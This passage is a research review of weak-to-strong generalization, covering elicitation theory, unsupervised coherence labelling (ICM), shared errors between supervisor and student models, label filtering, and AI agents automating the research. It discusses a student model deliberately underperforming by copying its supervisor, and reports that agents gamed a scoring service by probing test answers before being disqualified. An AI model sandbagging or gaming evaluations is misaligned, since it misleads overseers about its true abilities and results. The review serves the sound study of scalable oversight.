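The weight $a$ starts at 1 and falls during training. The first bracket is the squared distance at the edge of the region. In the second bracket, $\mu$ is the strength of the pull towards the truth, $\phi$ is the most that the supervisor's errors can distort this pull, and the term with the step size $\delta$ comes from the noise of learning from one example at a time.

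The paper presents this as how students surpass their supervisors, but the bound doesn't compare the two. Training on the supervisor's labels exerts no pull at the supervisor's own position, so if the supervisor also lies in the region, the paper's inequality for the pull puts it within $\phi/\mu$ of the truth. The bound on the student's squared distance is therefore at least twice the supervisor's squared distance. If the supervisor lies outside the region, the student does end up closer to the truth, but pretraining had already put it closer. The theorem thus describes almost pure elicitation, because the knowledge comes from pretraining and the weak labels are needed only to choose between the direction that pretraining found and its exact opposite.

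For three example functions, the region of starting points proven to work extends only 0.6° to 6.1° from the truth, but in simulations, starting points up to about 50° away also worked.

The researchers then trained students from 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, which are copies of each model saved during pretraining. The students learned preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness from supervisors such as Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B. Students from the earliest checkpoints, such as the first 15 of Pythia, did not outperform their supervisor. Those from later checkpoints did, and accuracy then levelled off as pretraining continued. This is good evidence that size alone does not enable a student to outperform its supervisor, though a large model with so little training is not really a strong one.

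They also found that a linear probe's accuracy on a checkpoint closely predicted the student's accuracy, with an $R^2$ of about 0.90 for Pythia on one dataset. This correlation is less informative than it looks because the students were also linear classifiers on frozen internal representations, so probe accuracy and student accuracy measured nearly the same thing.

### Labels the model finds for itself

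Training without a supervisor tests more directly whether the model already has the knowledge. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) fine-tunes a pretrained model on labels that the model generates itself. The method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that do not contradict one another and in which the model can predict each label from all the others.

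Suppose the model has to label four claims as true or false: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, that cheating on a software test is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. Consistency requires exactly one true claim in each pair, which leaves four possible labellings. One favours honesty and cheating, and another favours lying and correct code. In both of these, the labels in one pair poorly predict the labels in the other. The remaining two favour either honesty and correct code or lying and cheating. The model assigns a higher probability to honesty and correct code because of what it has learned about the word "harmless".

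In practice, the search starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time. It repairs contradictions and usually keeps a change only if the total score improves. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 models trained on different labels.

| Task | ICM labels | Correct labels | One human label per example | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% | – | 75.1% |
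| Is this answer true or a common misconception? (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | – | 81.9% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 68.0% | – | 65.5% | 65.2% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | – | 77.0% |

The pretrained models often did no better than guessing on the first three tasks when the researchers simply asked them for answers. The models therefore held much more knowledge than their answers showed.

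The blog task bears most directly on ARC's worry that a model might report what people would believe instead of what it knows. Five human annotators were right only about 60% of the time, so a model that simulated them would have scored about the same, but ICM reached 80%. However, writers in pretraining data often state their gender, so the model could have learned the task from human writing even though most people do it poorly. Wen and colleagues also couldn't check whether Llama's training data contained their test sets.

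ICM fails when nothing points the model to the right concept. The researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, prompted the model only to judge which poem was better, and got accuracy no better than chance. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory that fits both ICM's successes and this failure. It treats the pretrained model as a prior, under which the most coherent set of answers is also the one with the shortest description. Truth is a short description of many label sets, unlike an invented preference for poems about the sun. Weak labels could help in this case, since even a noisy record of someone's choices would reveal that preference.

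The method also worked on a production model. Wen and colleagues used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on them, and used that model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. Another reward model, from Claude 4 Opus, judged the responses, so the comparison has the weaknesses of any learned reward. People still had to describe what counts as a better response, and Wen and colleagues say that people would have to check whether a model interprets such descriptions as intended.

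### When supervisor and student make the same mistakes

A student can correct its supervisor only where it would not have made the same mistake. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how much more they agree than their accuracy alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}.$$

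Suppose two models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 68% of questions, and the second model would repeat a fifth of the first one's mistakes. If they actually agree on 84%, $\kappa$ is 0.5, and the second model repeats three fifths of them. (The full measure also uses the models' probabilities and treats different wrong answers as disagreement.)

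In one study, researchers trained three students of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion, across 15 language tasks. Students gained less on tasks where they had resembled their supervisors before training, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of this correlation reflects differences in accuracy. After the researchers controlled for the accuracy gap between supervisor and student, the correlation was −0.35, which accounts for about 12% of the remaining variation. The result is statistically significant, but it doesn't establish that similarity reduces the gain, because nobody can yet make two models less alike without changing their abilities.

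Goel and colleagues then compared 130 public models on two collections of multiple-choice questions. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had developed them. If this continues, using one AI model to supervise another will become less useful. AI judges also tend to favor models similar to themselves. One Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67%, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%.

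These figures concern pairs of models, so they don't show whether language models share the mistakes of human supervisors. Goel and colleagues cite earlier work on image classifiers in which models trained on more data made errors more like people's. If language models follow the same pattern, students' errors will be less independent of their supervisors' errors when people provide the labels than they were in OpenAI's experiments, where that independence helped the students.

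Errors can also come from the data. An image classifier may learn that animals on grass are cows and animals on sand are camels, and then misjudge a cow on a beach. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) analyses a regression version of this problem. It uses one number for the share of unusual cases, such as cows on sand, in the supervisor's training data, and another for their share in the data the supervisor labels for the student. Both models can represent the true relationship, but the student represents backgrounds more simply and so needs fewer examples to learn it.

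If the two shares are equal, the student always outperforms its supervisor given enough weak labels. If they differ, the student may not outperform it even with unlimited labels, and the gain tends to shrink as the squared difference grows. The squared difference is sixteen times as large for shares of 10% and 50% as for shares of 10% and 20%. A developer who balances the student's data but leaves the supervisor's unbalanced could therefore lose some of the gain.

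Liu and colleagues propose training the student a second time, only on examples it is confident about, with a loss that tolerates wrong labels. This method doesn't require anyone to identify the atypical cases. They report consistent improvements over ordinary weak-to-strong training for ten pairs of models on image benchmarks such as Waterbirds, which shows birds against misleading backgrounds. The method relies on the student being right when it is confident, which is least certain when the student shares its supervisor's errors.

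### Whether the student shows what it knows

Goel and colleagues' experiment also gives an estimate of how much knowledge weak labels bring out. The students started at an average accuracy of 75.1%, and their supervisors averaged 79.2%. Training on weak labels raised the students to 82.5%, while training on correct labels raised them to 86.3%. These averages correspond to a PGR of about 46%.

On questions that the supervisor got wrong and the strong ceiling got right, the weakly trained students answered 71.9% correctly, so most of the strong model's knowledge came out despite the wrong labels. On questions that the supervisor got right and the strong ceiling got wrong, the students answered 42.2% correctly. Goel and colleagues conclude that these correct answers could only come from knowledge the supervisor passed on, but a second strong model trained on correct labels would also get some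 of these questions right by chance. Still, a supervisor that knows different things from its student can probably teach it something new as well as elicit what it already knows.

Human annotators on the blog task labelled 48 examples for use in a prompt and got about 26 right. The model was much less accurate when prompted with these labels than with ICM. Labels so close to random contain almost no information about the task, so this result shows only that supervision can be too weak to elicit anything.

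None of the students in these experiments had learned to hide what it knew. A model that deliberately underperforms would be a harder case, because weak labels can reward it for doing so. Suppose a supervisor is right 70% of the time and a student could be right 90% of the time, with independent errors. If the student answers as well as it can, it agrees with 66% of the supervisor's labels. If it copies the supervisor, it agrees with all of them. Training on weak labels would therefore correct a student that pretended to be worse than its supervisor, but not one that hid its extra ability by copying the supervisor. ICM offers no obvious protection either, since it takes its labels from the model's own predictions.

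Evidence from inside the model may help, as it did with models trained to make errors whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt. To test weak supervision itself, researchers could train a strong model to answer badly on purpose, train it further on weak labels, and measure how much accuracy returns on the questions the weak supervisor got wrong. Recovery on the questions the supervisor got right would not be enough, because the model could achieve it by imitating the labels.

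### Choosing which labels to trust

The newest methods try to remove wrong labels before the student sees them. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal state whether the supervisor's answer is right. They train it on questions with known answers, apply it to other questions, and keep only the most trusted labels. The table gives some of their results as percentages. AIME is a competition for strong secondary-school mathematicians.

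| Task and models | Supervisor | Student before training | Unfiltered weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, OLMo2 1B to 13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| AIME, Qwen3 1.7B to 8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo2 1B to 13B | 28.5 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 6.9 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

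How good these results look depends on the starting point used to measure progress. On general knowledge, the student had a PGR of 81% before any training because it was already far better than its supervisor. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure progress from the untrained student. By this measure, which is stricter here, unfiltered labels recovered 12% of the possible improvement and trusted labels recovered 96%. For OLMo2 on chess, their measure is more generous, giving 76% compared with a PGR of 50%.

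In the last row, the student scored higher with trusted labels than with correct ones, mainly because the filter also chose more useful puzzles. When the student was trained on the dataset's correct moves for those same puzzles, it scored 43.6%, much more than with correct moves for randomly chosen puzzles. A fair ceiling would therefore be the score with correct labels on the same puzzles.

The trusted labels for general knowledge were 98% correct, so the student had few errors to overcome. The problem then is to recognise which of a weak supervisor's answers are correct, and the filter needs labelled questions to learn this. The filter carried over from easier to harder mathematics and between sets of multiple-choice questions, but did worse when the format changed, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. It is still unknown whether it would carry over from tasks that people can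 judge to tasks that they can't.

Most of these tasks have short, definite answers. *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* (Ye, Xiao and Hui, 2025) reports that students also outperformed their supervisors in those three areas, which are closer to alignment practice.

### Methods that AI agents found

The largest reported improvement came from AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 try to raise the PGR on chat preferences, with a Qwen model of half a billion parameters supervising one of 4 billion. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

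Several of their methods combine weak labels with the student's own knowledge. One finds a direction in the student's internal representations that separates better replies from worse ones, and uses the weak labels to decide which end is better, much as in the pretraining theorem. It then rewards the student for preferring the same reply when the order of the two is swapped. Another method keeps the half of the weak labels that best fit the student's representations of the examples.

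The figure of 0.97 probably overstates performance on new data. The agents could submit predictions to a scoring service as often as they liked, so they could use test scores to guide their search. Some agents kept whichever random starting point scored best. Others worked out individual test answers by changing one prediction and seeing how the score changed. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers detected and disqualified attempts to game the set-up.

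Tests on other tasks are better evidence. The agents' best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, and the best human-tuned method had about half that PGR on code. A second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on code. It relied on the student's untrained judgments, which were much worse for code. The researchers did adjust the methods' settings for each new task, but not the methods themselves.

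The gains did not carry over to a production model. On chat preferences with Claude Sonnet 4, one of the agents' methods improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues give its PGR as 0.78, so the best method may not have been tested. Wen and colleagues blame the way they elicited the pretrained model's preferences, which produced signals too weak to correct the labels. ICM had succeeded with the same generation of Claude, so the null result doesn't show that the model lacked the knowledge. It shows instead that a method which recovers nearly everything in a small model can recover almost nothing in a large one if the preferences are elicited poorly.

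### What would settle the matter

A convincing experiment would use tasks whose answers nobody had written down before the model's pretraining ended, such as predicting the results of future laboratory experiments or judging open mathematical statements that a machine-checked proof might later decide. The supervisors should be people. Because random mistakes would make the test too easy, they should work under conditions that lead them to make the same mistakes, such as a misleading rule of thumb that most of them believe.

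The researchers would train the student on these people's labels and record its answers before the true ones were known. They could then use half of the true answers to train the strong ceiling and the other half to test both models. With 1,000 test questions, the margin of error for an accuracy near 70% is about three percentage points. That is precise enough if the supervisors score 60% and the ceiling 80%, but not if they are only five points apart.

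The most important measurement would be the student's accuracy on questions that most of the supervisors got wrong in the same way. If the student corrected those shared errors about as often as random ones, that would greatly strengthen the case that weak labels elicit knowledge it already has. Repeating them with more confidence than its supervisors would instead greatly strengthen the case that the student inherits their blind spots.

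Some questions are answered only with time, and those answers could also improve training by supplying a few correct labels. Li and Cai prove that, for linear students, combining weak supervisors with a few correct labels can beat every method that uses the correct labels alone. This holds when the correct labels are few compared with the complexity of the task and the best combination of supervisors already captures most of the truth.
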